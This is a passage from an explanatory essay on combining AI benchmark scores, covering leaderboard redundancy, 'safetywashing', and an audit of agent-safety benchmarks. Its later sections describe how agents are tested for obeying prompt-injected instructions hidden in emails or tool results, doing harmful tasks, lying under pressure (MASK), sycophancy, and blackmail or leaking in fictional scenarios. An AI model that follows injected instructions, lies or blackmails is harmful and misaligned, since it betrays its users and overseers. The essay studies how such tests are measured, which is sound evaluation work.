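- *BBH*, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- *MATH*, which here includes only the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- *GPQA*, graduate-level science questions
- *MuSR*, which asks models to combine many pieces of information without strict formal logic
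- *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions

The leaderboard rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 100, then averaged the six. On a test with four options per question, for example, 40% correct became 20. A model's score didn't depend on the other models, so unlike in HELM, adding a model couldn't change the order of two others. The problem here is that all six benchmarks counted equally.

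### Counting directions of variation

Each model's six benchmark scores can serve as the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space. The points would lie along a line if all six benchmarks measured the same thing, and would form a round cloud if the benchmarks were unrelated and their scores equally spread out.

*Effective dimensionality* puts a number on this shape. It starts from the covariance matrix, which lists how much each score varies and how much each pair of scores varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, written λ, are the variances of the cloud along its *principal components*. The first component is the direction in which the models differ most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the others. Then

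effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

This equals λ²/λ² = 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and (kλ)²/(kλ²) = k if the variation is spread equally over k directions. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the same definition, which physicists call the participation ratio.

There is a simple formula for k scores with equal correlations. Standardise them so that each has a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two. The first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r and each of the others is 1 − r. They add up to k, and their squares add up to k + k(k − 1)r², so

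effective dimensionality = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²).

With six scores and r = 0.7, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and five of 0.3. The result is 36/20.7 = 1.74.

The formula for effective dimensionality resembles the one for the effective number of metrics, but it uses the correlation between scores across candidates instead of the correlation between the metrics' errors. It measures in how many ways the candidates differ. If six metrics correlate at 0.7, their effective dimensionality is 1.74 regardless of why they correlate. Their effective number is 6 if the correlation comes entirely from the quality they are meant to measure, and 1.33 if it comes entirely from shared errors. Effective dimensionality also squares r, which removes its sign, so two negatively correlated scores count as overlapping just as much as two positively correlated ones.

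### One strong signal and several weak ones

*BenchScope* found an effective dimensionality of 1.66 for the leaderboard's six scores, and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subgroups of models. The first component accounts for 76% of the variation, and the rest is spread over several weaker ones, so "about two signals" doesn't mean that the benchmarks measure two separate abilities.

BBH and MMLU-Pro are the most correlated pair, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which correlates most weakly with the other benchmarks, changes it by 0.30.

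*BenchScope* divides 1.7 by six and concludes that only 28% of the scores carry independent information, which makes the other 4.3 scores redundant. This overstates the redundancy. In the example of six scores that all correlate at 0.7, the same division gives 29%, yet the other five scores predict only 64% of the variance in each one, so none is redundant in the sense of adding almost nothing. Part of the remaining 36% could be noise, but effective dimensionality can't show how much.

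The overlap still affects the ranking, because the average counts twice whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro share. Removing MMLU-Pro gives a ranking whose Kendall's tau with the original is 0.946, so only about 2.7% of pairs swap, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But the leader drops to fourth, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. Removing IFEval instead lowers tau to 0.83, and roughly 8.5% of pairs swap.

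*BenchScope* also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking. That set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, even though they are near-copies, because the full ranking counts their shared signal twice and a subset matches it better by doing the same. Agreement with the original ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose a subset if the original weights are in doubt.

### Random weights

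The choice of one sixth per benchmark isn't based on a careful study showing that all six matter equally. To test how much the weights affect which model ranks first, *BenchScope* drew them at random 10,000 times from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1. The distribution's parameter α controls how unequal the weights tend to be.

| α | Average weight and standard deviation | Draws in which the leader changes |
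|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% ± 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 17% ± 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 17% ± 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 17% ± 29 points | 63% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% comes from treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, which allows very lopsided weights. On average, the heaviest benchmark gets 41% of the weight and the lightest 3%. The figures of 12% and 19% are more relevant to someone who thinks all six benchmarks matter about equally.

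A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one under the new weights, or closely related to it. With α = 1, 23 models led at least one draw, but *BenchScope* doesn't report how far the original leader fell. The individual scores show the average's limits more clearly. The overall leader ranks 441st on MATH, so someone looking for a model to solve mathematics problems would do better to sort by that column.

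### How well can one number follow two scores?

Changing the weights can't help much if two scores conflict. *BenchScope* also examined 188 models with more detailed public results, a set that over-represents well-known models. Across the 188, MATH and MuSR had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

There is a limit to how well any summary can follow both. Let s₁ and s₂ be two standardised scores with correlation r, and let c be any standardised summary score. The correlation of c with s₁ plus its correlation with s₂ equals the covariance of c with the sum s₁ + s₂. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are 1 for c and √(2 + 2r) for the sum. The two correlations therefore add up to at most √(2 + 2r), and the smaller one can be at most half of that:

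√(2 + 2r) / 2 = √((1 + r)/2)

An equally weighted average reaches this ceiling. *BenchScope* states the result for weighted sums with positive weights, but this argument applies to any way of calculating a single number.

| Correlation between the two scores | Highest correlation a summary can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 (BBH and MMLU-Pro) | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 (MATH and MuSR, 188 models) | 0.42 |

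Giving MATH three times the weight of MuSR raises the summary's correlation with MATH to 0.95, but lowers its correlation with MuSR to −0.37. The summary would then tend to put the models that are best at MuSR near the bottom. (The derivation uses ordinary correlations, so with rank correlations it is exact only if ranks replace the scores.)

A composite score therefore represents its parts best when they overlap most. Averaging two nearly identical scores loses almost no information, but there is also little need to report both. When the scores conflict, their average may not be useful to anyone, so readers need to see them separately.

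### Why a correlation can change sign

Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between MATH and MuSR is about +0.5, compared with −0.64 among the 188 models. *BenchScope*'s introduction attributes the difference to model size and calls it an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses in the pooled data. But the paper's later results don't fit this explanation. With size held constant, the correlation is still −0.63 among the 188 models and +0.32 among the 3,502 models in the full table whose size is known. It is also positive in all seven subgroups, some of which contain only models of similar size.

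The reversal more likely comes from which models are in the smaller set and how their developers trained them, a possibility *BenchScope* also raises. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that

MATH = G + D and MuSR = G − D,

where G is general ability and D is a style of training that helps with one benchmark and hurts the other. If G and D are independent, the correlation between the scores is

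(variance of G − variance of D) / (variance of G + variance of D).

In a broad population where G has a variance of 3 and D a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. Among models of similar ability, where the variance of G is only 0.22 and the variance of D is still 1, it is −0.64. The trade-off is equally strong in both groups, but large differences in ability hide it in the broad population.

Some evidence supports a trade-off of this kind. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) used answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard to separate general ability from the skills specific to each benchmark. Models submitted with a chat template, which usually means their developers had trained them to follow instructions, did much better on the skills specific to IFEval and slightly better on those specific to MATH. They did worse on those specific to MuSR, although that estimate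 was much less stable than the one for IFEval. The data are observational, so they can't prove that instruction training causes the lower MuSR performance.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* found that differences in general capability hid a negative correlation between two benchmarks, one for spatial reasoning about videos and one for perception across several images. Their correlation was 0.002 before the audit controlled for general capability, estimated from nine other benchmarks, and −0.36 afterwards.

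How redundant a set of benchmarks is therefore depends on the models being compared. *BenchScope* sorted the leaderboard by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for 500 neighbouring models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. Sorting by average score may itself have changed the correlations within each group, so these figures are hard to interpret as a trend in how models develop. Still, two benchmarks that agree across thousands of models may not be interchangeable for someone choosing between a few leading ones.

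### 4,576 entries are not 4,576 independent models

Many entries on the leaderboard are closely related. They include fine-tunes, *merges*, which combine the internal numbers of several models, and *quantizations*, which store those numbers less precisely so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and add that it biases estimates towards the most popular model families.

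For the MATH–MuSR correlation among the 188 models, *BenchScope* gives a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.54, almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 188 unrelated models. If family resemblance left only as much information as 30 unrelated models (an invented figure), the interval would run from −0.81 to −0.36. The two benchmarks would still conflict within that set, but the ceiling on a composite could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.57.

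Hardy and colleagues tried to correct for the dependence between models in a regression on 4,281 of them. It treats each model's ability as the sum of four parts:

ability = effect of size + effect of training type + effect of contributor + remainder

The contributor effect is the same for all models from one source. If one developer's twenty models are all unusually good for their size, the regression can attribute this to the developer instead of treating it as twenty separate findings about size. A separate analysis suggests that this matters, since contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variation in scores, twice as much as the models' architecture. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%.

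The correction is incomplete, because models that different contributors fine-tuned from the same base model still count as unrelated. Tests of whether models share an ancestor, such as those that sorted the 21 Llama models into six families, could provide better groups. Resampling whole families would then give more accurate error bars for the correlations.

The regression also produced a new ranking by general ability. Its rank correlation with the published ranking was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise. This is probably true, but the two rankings also measure different things. A model that reached the top through unusually good instruction following would lose that advantage in a ranking of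 general ability, even if the scores had no noise.

### Two other audits

Two audits from 2026 cover newer models and more benchmarks. The one on physical AI has scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 benchmarks for AI agents and tests eight models, each with two *harnesses*, the software that lets a model use tools and work with files.

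| Benchmarks | Candidates | Variation along the first component | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Open LLM Leaderboard) | 4,576 models | 76% | 1.7 |
| 12 (physical AI) | 51 models | 55% | at most 3.1 |
| 54 (agents) | 16 model–harness combinations | 67% | about 2.1 |

The last two values in the final column are derived from the shares of variance that the audits report. They suggest that a longer list of benchmarks doesn't necessarily contain many more independent signals. But the agent study would have had a strong first component whatever it measured, because its eight models range from small, cheap ones to the leading models of three companies. Its second component, which accounts for 10% of the variation, separates one harness from the others.

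The physical-AI audit gives the clearest example of near-duplicate benchmarks changing a ranking. The 66 correlations between its benchmarks are all positive and average 0.49, but two tests of pointing at the right place in an image correlate at 0.86, and two tests of spatial relations and visual perception correlate at 0.88. When the audit replaced each of these pairs with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, fell eight. The audit doesn't claim the new order is correct, since merging the pairs is also a choice.

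To find benchmarks that add new information, Shi and colleagues started with the one least correlated with the rest, then repeatedly added the one with the weakest correlation to those already chosen. Once they had chosen 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one of them. They conclude that about 12 benchmarks capture most of the independent signal.

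There are two reasons to doubt that number. First, the 16 combinations contain only eight models, and with eight unrelated candidates, two unrelated benchmarks reach a correlation of 0.7 in either direction about 6% of the time. A benchmark compared with 12 others would often reach 0.7 with at least one of them by chance. Second, some of the 12 may seem independent only because they are noisy, as with the SAEBench metrics. CodePDE, the first one chosen, has only five tasks, and SLDBench has eight. The physical-AI audit gives the same warning about its own least predictable benchmarks.

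A second test in the same study hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest. StrongReject, a safety benchmark that tests whether models can be made to help with harmful requests, was among the most redundant by this measure, with a typical prediction error of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet it is one of the 12 supposedly independent benchmarks, as is BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly.

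The two tests can contradict each other when nearly all models have similar scores, because each score is then easy to predict to within 0.03 but their order is hard to predict. This may have happened here, since the average StrongReject score was 0.92. A small error in points can also matter a great deal on a safety benchmark. A model that resists 92% of attacks lets through 60% more than one that resists 95% (eight in every hundred rather than five).

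### What effective dimensionality misses

Effective dimensionality calculated from individual pass-or-fail results is usually higher than the number of real abilities. In *BenchScope*'s simulations with a known number of abilities, the estimate was 1.5 to 8 times too high, because luck on each question adds many small directions of variation. For BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,140 tasks, the estimate was 29. Only eight components were larger than those in shuffled data, and only one or two looked similar in both halves when *BenchScope* split the models into two groups.

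*The Evaluation Blind Spot* includes a corrected version that uses only the eigenvalues it classifies as signal. The problem should be smaller for the leaderboard's six scores, each of which averages hundreds or thousands of answers. For these scores, the measure can err the other way, because when one component dominates, smaller but real differences barely affect it. For example, the effect of instruction training on IFEval is one of the most stable results in the study by Hardy and colleagues, even though the suite has an effective dimensionality of 1.7.

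Effective dimensionality is also a poor target for benchmark designers. The six scores that correlate at 0.7 have an effective dimensionality of 1.74. Adding a seventh sound test with the same correlations raises it to 1.78, while adding a column of random numbers instead raises it to 2.26. *BenchScope* warns against using the measure to judge quality, and notes that a low value is appropriate for a benchmark meant to test one thing.

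The most serious objection for safety is that correlations describe typical models, while a safety test may exist to catch an exception. Suppose 100 models take two tests, one on ordinary harmful requests and one on requests for help with biological weapons. Both tests rank the models in the same order, except that the model ranked fifth on the first test is last on the second. The rank correlation is 0.945, and the effective dimensionality of the pair is only about 1.06.

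*BenchScope*'s guidelines treat two benchmarks with a correlation above 0.9 as redundant and suggest that one can be dropped "without information loss". They also acknowledge that highly correlated tests may measure different abilities that happen to occur together in current models. In this example, dropping the second test would leave the ranking almost unchanged, and the one model that readily helps with biological weapons would stay in fifth place.

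## Safetywashing: safety benchmarks that follow general capability

The benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard overlap mostly because they all depend on general ability, which that leaderboard was meant to measure. On a safety leaderboard the same overlap is misleading, since a bigger model could rank higher without anyone having made it safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely followed general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

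Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who both worked on *Safetywashing*, had made its underlying argument earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They proposed that safety researchers show an improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities, because a method that raises both together may do no more for safety than ordinary progress would have done.

### From twelve benchmarks to one capability score

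Ren and colleagues started with a table of 26 open chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, BBH and a set of school mathematics problems. They standardised each column, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. Then they calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread.)

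Suppose there are three benchmarks. Mathematics and science correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.4 with a word-prediction test. The weights that give the weighted sum the largest variance are 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46. That variance is 2.09 out of a total of 3, so the weighted sum captures 70% of the variation. A model that scores 1 on mathematics, 1 on science and −1 on word prediction gets 0.63 + 0.63 − 0.46 = 0.80. A model that scores 1 on mathematics, −1 on science and 1 on word prediction gets only 0.46, even though the two models have the same unweighted average.

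In the real table, the component captured 70.8% of the variation. For 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, it captured 78.3%.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked why they hadn't simply averaged the benchmarks. adamk replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish better between models. But standardised benchmarks all have the same spread, so what earns a benchmark more weight is its correlation with the others, as the example shows. Near-copies among the 12 would therefore increase their own weight. This probably matters little here. adamk expected an average to give very similar results, and in the example the two summaries correlate at 0.997.

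Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another among chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. With 26 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks would be above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in twenty. The study's models are less independent than that, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The study can therefore distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.2, but not 0.45 from 0.35.

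### What the safety benchmarks followed

These are some of the results for chat models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and *scalable oversight* means supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully check on their own.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY, questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS, recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
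| Robustness | ANLI, language questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple-choice questions about misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Alignment | MT-Bench, graded conversations | 0.79 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval, decisions about people from different groups | 0.33 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs, common stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI, harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
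| Machine ethics | Sycophancy, repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Weapons | WMDP, dangerous biology knowledge | −0.88 |

A safety area's name is a poor guide to how closely its benchmarks follow general capability. In machine ethics, one benchmark has a correlation of 0.82 with capability and another has −0.67. The first seems to test knowing what is right and the second acting on it, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations. Later papers have used two of the study's other safety benchmarks to measure capability. The study listed the science questions in GPQA under scalable oversight (0.78) and the votes on LMArena under alignment (0.62). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as half of its capability measure, and *PropensityBench* (2025) used LMArena as its only one.

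The correlation with capability also depends on the scoring rule. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA and a grader checks only whether the answers are true, the correlation falls to 0.33, because "I have no comment" counts as true. It rises to 0.73 if answers must also be informative.

Calibration gives the clearest example. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers are right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. If p is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence, this term is the average of p(1 − p). A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the accuracy term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the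 more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues say that weapons benchmarks such as WMDP generally aren't prone to safetywashing, because their scores get worse as capability increases. But a score that has a correlation of −0.88 with capability is almost as predictable from it as one with a correlation of 0.89. A weak model can get a good safety score on WMDP by answering many biology questions incorrectly.

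### How newer models have changed the picture

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has revised some of its findings, most of all on truthfulness. Among early models, larger ones did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but this trend later reversed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which developers mistake for honesty. MASK separates the two by asking about the same fact in different ways. It uses neutral questions to establish what the model treats as true and another prompt that pressures it to state something false, and it counts a lie if the answers conflict.

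Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation may partly result from how MASK scores honesty. It doesn't count a model's statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief for the statement to contradict. If small models lack consistent beliefs more often, they will look more honest than they are.

The finding on jailbreaks may also have changed. In 2024 the correlations between capability and resistance to jailbreaks ranged from −0.28 to −0.43 for three types of attack. Wang and colleagues used different attacks and found a correlation of 0.08 across 21 models, then 0.34 across an expanded set of 41. The margins of error are too wide to show that these two correlations really differ, but neither suggests that stronger models are easier to jailbreak. The same study tested whether models avoid blackmail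 and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding this behavior was −0.44 in the smaller set and −0.16 in the larger one, again with wide margins of error.

Other recent results support the claim that models can become more capable without becoming safer. *PropensityBench*, which measures how readily models acting as agents behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena scores. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on situations involving human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability score, but 0.09 points lower on its harm score, where higher is safer.

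### Three kinds of safety, one ranking

Suppose a safety leaderboard averages four metrics, three of which follow capability. This table uses invented scores and lists the models from most to least capable.

| Model | Ethics knowledge | Truthfulness | User preference | Jailbreak resistance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 85 | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| X | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 77 |
| Y | 70 | 68 | 71 | 43 | 63 |
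| Z | 60 | 58 | 61 | 69 | 62 |

Jailbreak resistance has a rank correlation of 0 with capability, but the overall ranking matches the capability ranking exactly. Mean rank and pairwise majority give the same order. If the leaderboard averages the first three metrics before combining the result with jailbreak resistance, the order becomes X, W, Z, Y.

The general case is worse than it looks from the individual correlations. Let each of the three metrics be 0.8 times capability plus 0.6 times a remainder of its own, with everything standardised and independent. Adding up all four metrics gives

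2.4 × capability + three remainders + the independent metric.

The total has variance 2.4² + 3 × 0.6² + 1 = 7.84, so its standard deviation is 2.8. It correlates with capability at 2.4/2.8 = 0.86 and with the independent metric at 1/2.8 = 0.36. The total follows capability more closely than any of its parts because their shared capability component adds up while the remainders partly cancel out. Readers who see three different labels may think that three kinds of safety agree.

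Averaging can also hide the influence of capability when some metrics correlate with it positively and others negatively. If two of the four metrics correlate with capability at 0.8 and the other two at −0.8, roughly as TruthfulQA and WMDP do, their average has no correlation with capability. Checking only the average would therefore miss that capability accounts for most of the variance in each metric.

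### Dropping, reporting or adjusting

The simplest remedy is to drop metrics that correlate with capability. In the invented table, this leaves jailbreak resistance, which gives the order X, Z, W, Y. Dropping the metrics prevents the repeated counting but discards whatever else those metrics measure. If the designers drop metrics with strong correlations in either direction, they also lose WMDP, which measures a danger that grows as models improve.

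Dropping these metrics doesn't remove every kind of duplicate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A single common factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with a test that rewards answering harmless requests, so they both appear to measure how strictly a model refuses. These two benchmarks could still dominate an average after its designers had removed every metric related to capability.

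The first recommendation in *Safetywashing* is to publish each metric's correlation with capability beside its scores, which takes little work and keeps all the information. The correlation should come with a list of the models used, because it can change with their training. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. For ambiguous questions on the bias benchmark BBQ, it was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models.

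Readers also need to know how much the scores vary. In the comments on the LessWrong post, nostalgebraist pointed out that a benchmark whose scores hardly change is of little use for advertising, even if it follows capability closely, and adamk largely agreed. If ordinary progress moves a score by one point and a new safety technique moves it by ten, the technique will still stand out.

The most drastic remedy is to rank models on what remains after removing capability. Wang and colleagues used a version of this to study how agent-safety scores relate to other tests. They converted the scores to ranks, fitted a straight line predicting each score's rank from the capability rank, and kept the differences from the line. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the line is

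expected safety rank = 5.5 + 0.8 × (capability rank − 5.5).

The most capable model has an expected safety rank of 1.9, so if it ranks third, it is 1.1 places worse than expected. The ninth most capable model has an expected rank of 8.3, so if it ranks seventh, it is 1.3 places better than expected. The adjusted ranking therefore places the seventh-safest model above the third-safest.

The adjustment can remove only measured capability, and Wang and colleagues note that their measure, based on MMLU and GPQA, covers static knowledge but not planning or tool use. The fitted line depends on which models are in the table, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others, as can happen with mean win rate. The adjustment also makes noise a larger share of the variance. If a metric correlates with capability at 0.8, removing capability leaves 36% of its variance, so noise that made up 16% of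 the original variance makes up 44% of what is left.

Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks whose design already excludes capability, such as calibration error instead of the Brier score, and don't recommend ranking on adjusted scores. They argue that rules about how to use a benchmark have a poor record. Earlier researchers had proposed robustness metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted back to metrics that didn't.

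The Center for AI Safety, where many contributors to the Safetywashing paper work, has a leaderboard that ranks models separately by risk and capability. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the leaderboard's Risk Index averages six tests of behaviour, including MASK and MACHIAVELLI. When the leaderboard launched, Gemini 3 Pro led the text and vision capability rankings but came ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and ranked as the safest.

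### Should safety improve with capability?

The main objection to removing capability from a safety score is that some models are unsafe because they aren't capable enough. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files, a model that understands the instruction is safer. Adjusting for capability removes this improvement from the score, even though the metric should measure it. If safety is 0.8 times capability plus 0.6 times an uncorrelated remainder, with all three standardized, the adjusted score correlates with true safety at only 0.6.

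*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers through long tasks, gives some evidence that safety scores follow general capability. Models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely, especially among proprietary models. The comparison left out runs that failed for reasons unrelated to safety, so the stronger models didn't score higher just because they finished more tasks. But capability wasn't enough to make a model safe, and *LPS-Bench* lists safety training among the likely causes of the trend.

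Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and adamk and colleagues write that they aren't claiming safety and capability are unrelated. They argue that safety researchers should prioritize problems that growth won't solve, because safety properties that improve as models grow will improve anyway. They add that overall risk can rise even while truthfulness improves, because the same models contain more knowledge about weapons.

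Adjusting safety scores for general capability is useful for deciding which research to fund, or whether a company deserves credit for a safety advance. It doesn't help someone choosing a model to deploy. That person needs the model least likely to cause harm in the job at hand, even if a less safe model does better than its capability would predict. The unadjusted scores are the right ones for that choice, provided the metrics measure harms that matter in the job.

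Even for judging research, a correlation doesn't show why safety and capability rise together. The commenter shash42 noted that more capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have worked more on safety. Regressing out capability would then remove the effect of that work. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and suggested calculating them among models with similar training, or within one family. Wang and colleagues later did something similar and found that, within individual developers' models, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their capability scores were similar.

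The proposal is also in tension with the ideal that adamk and colleagues describe, which is training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If developers achieved this for jailbreak resistance, its correlation with capability would rise, and a leaderboard that drops capability-related metrics would remove the evidence of their success.

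## Four agent-safety benchmarks: can one score replace another?

Safety metrics can disagree simply because they test different behaviour, regardless of any effect of general capability. This matters when someone treats one metric as a measure of safety as a whole. For example, a developer who wants to build an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as email or banking software, may pick the model with the best score on a single safety benchmark. In their July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues tested whether a different benchmark would lead to the same choice. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code.

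### Judging, resisting and refusing

The first benchmark, *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), contains 569 logs of agents at work, which people labelled safe or unsafe. The model under test reads a log and decides whether the agent's actions were safe, but takes no actions itself.

Two of the benchmarks test resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a product review. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 short cases. In each case, the model receives one tool result with an instruction hidden in it. The score is how often the model obeys, not counting outputs in an invalid format.

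*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic test, with 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software and 629 attack cases. The agent has to choose its own tools and finish the user's task. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. This avoids the need for a language-model grader, which the hidden instructions might also fool.

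The fourth benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), tests agents when the user is the attacker. It has 110 openly harmful, multi-step tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. A checklist gives partial credit for the steps an agent completes. Refusals have a separate score, and each task has a harmless counterpart that shows whether the model could have done the work.

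### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's leaderboard ranks models by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe logs that it catches. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe log, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of logs that are unsafe, so

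F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

The audit's version of R-Judge has 571 logs, of which 301 are unsafe (p = 0.527), so labelling every log unsafe gives F1 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave valid answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe logs to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe logs, the most of any model, but its F1 was only 0.012 higher than the score for labelling every log unsafe.

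F1 behaves this way because it doesn't directly count the safe logs that a model correctly identifies. *Balanced accuracy* counts them by averaging recall with *specificity*, the share of safe logs identified as safe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, as does one that always answers "safe".

The original R-Judge results show the same problem. On the prompt-injection logs, a Llama 2 model correctly labelled 91.5% of the unsafe logs but only 7.5% of the safe ones, while a Mistral model correctly labelled 15.5% of the unsafe logs and 91.1% of the safe ones. Their F1 scores were 63 and 25 out of 100, but their balanced accuracies are 49.5% and 53.3%, so neither did much better than guessing. The gap in F1 mostly reflects which answer each model gave more often. Yuan and colleagues compared their 11 models with random guessing, and four did better. Only GPT-4o did better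 than always giving the same answer.

The choice of scoring rule also affects whether R-Judge looks like the kind of capability test Ren and colleagues warned about. Across 20 models, R-Judge's rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity. Converting the scores to ranks before combining them with other metrics wouldn't help, because the constant answer would still rank above five real models.

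### Eighteen models in three orders

Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows three of these models, with each one's rank among the 18 in brackets. Higher scores are safer. InjecAgent robustness is one minus the attack success rate, and AgentHarm safety is one minus the harm score.

| Model | R-Judge balanced accuracy | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety | Mean rank |
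|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 0.79 (2) | 0.88 (5) | 0.76 (5) | 4.0 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 (17) | 0.32 (17) | 0.89 (1) | 11.7 (14) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.71 (9=) | 0.81 (9) | 0.24 (17=) | 12.0 (15) |

The mean rank, calculated here from the published scores, puts Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Large next to each other. Yet they are at opposite ends of the list for a developer worried about malicious users, and Mistral-Large is a much better choice for one worried about malicious emails. Reporting the standard deviation of each model's ranks, as LATEC does for explanation methods, would help warn readers of such differences. The standard deviation is 1.4 for Nova-Lite, 3.9 for Mistral-Large and 7.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

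Llama-3.1-8B may rank first on AgentHarm partly because it fails at harmful tasks it attempts, since the harm score treats a failed attempt much like a refusal. Debenedetti and colleagues found similarly that weaker models were often harder to attack on AgentDojo because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. The InjecAgent score instead excludes invalid outputs, so Llama-3.1-8B's robustness of 32% describes only the 116 of its 300 outputs that were valid. If the invalid outputs count as safe, its robustness rises to 74% and it moves from 17th place to 13th. If they count as successful attacks, its robustness falls to 12%.

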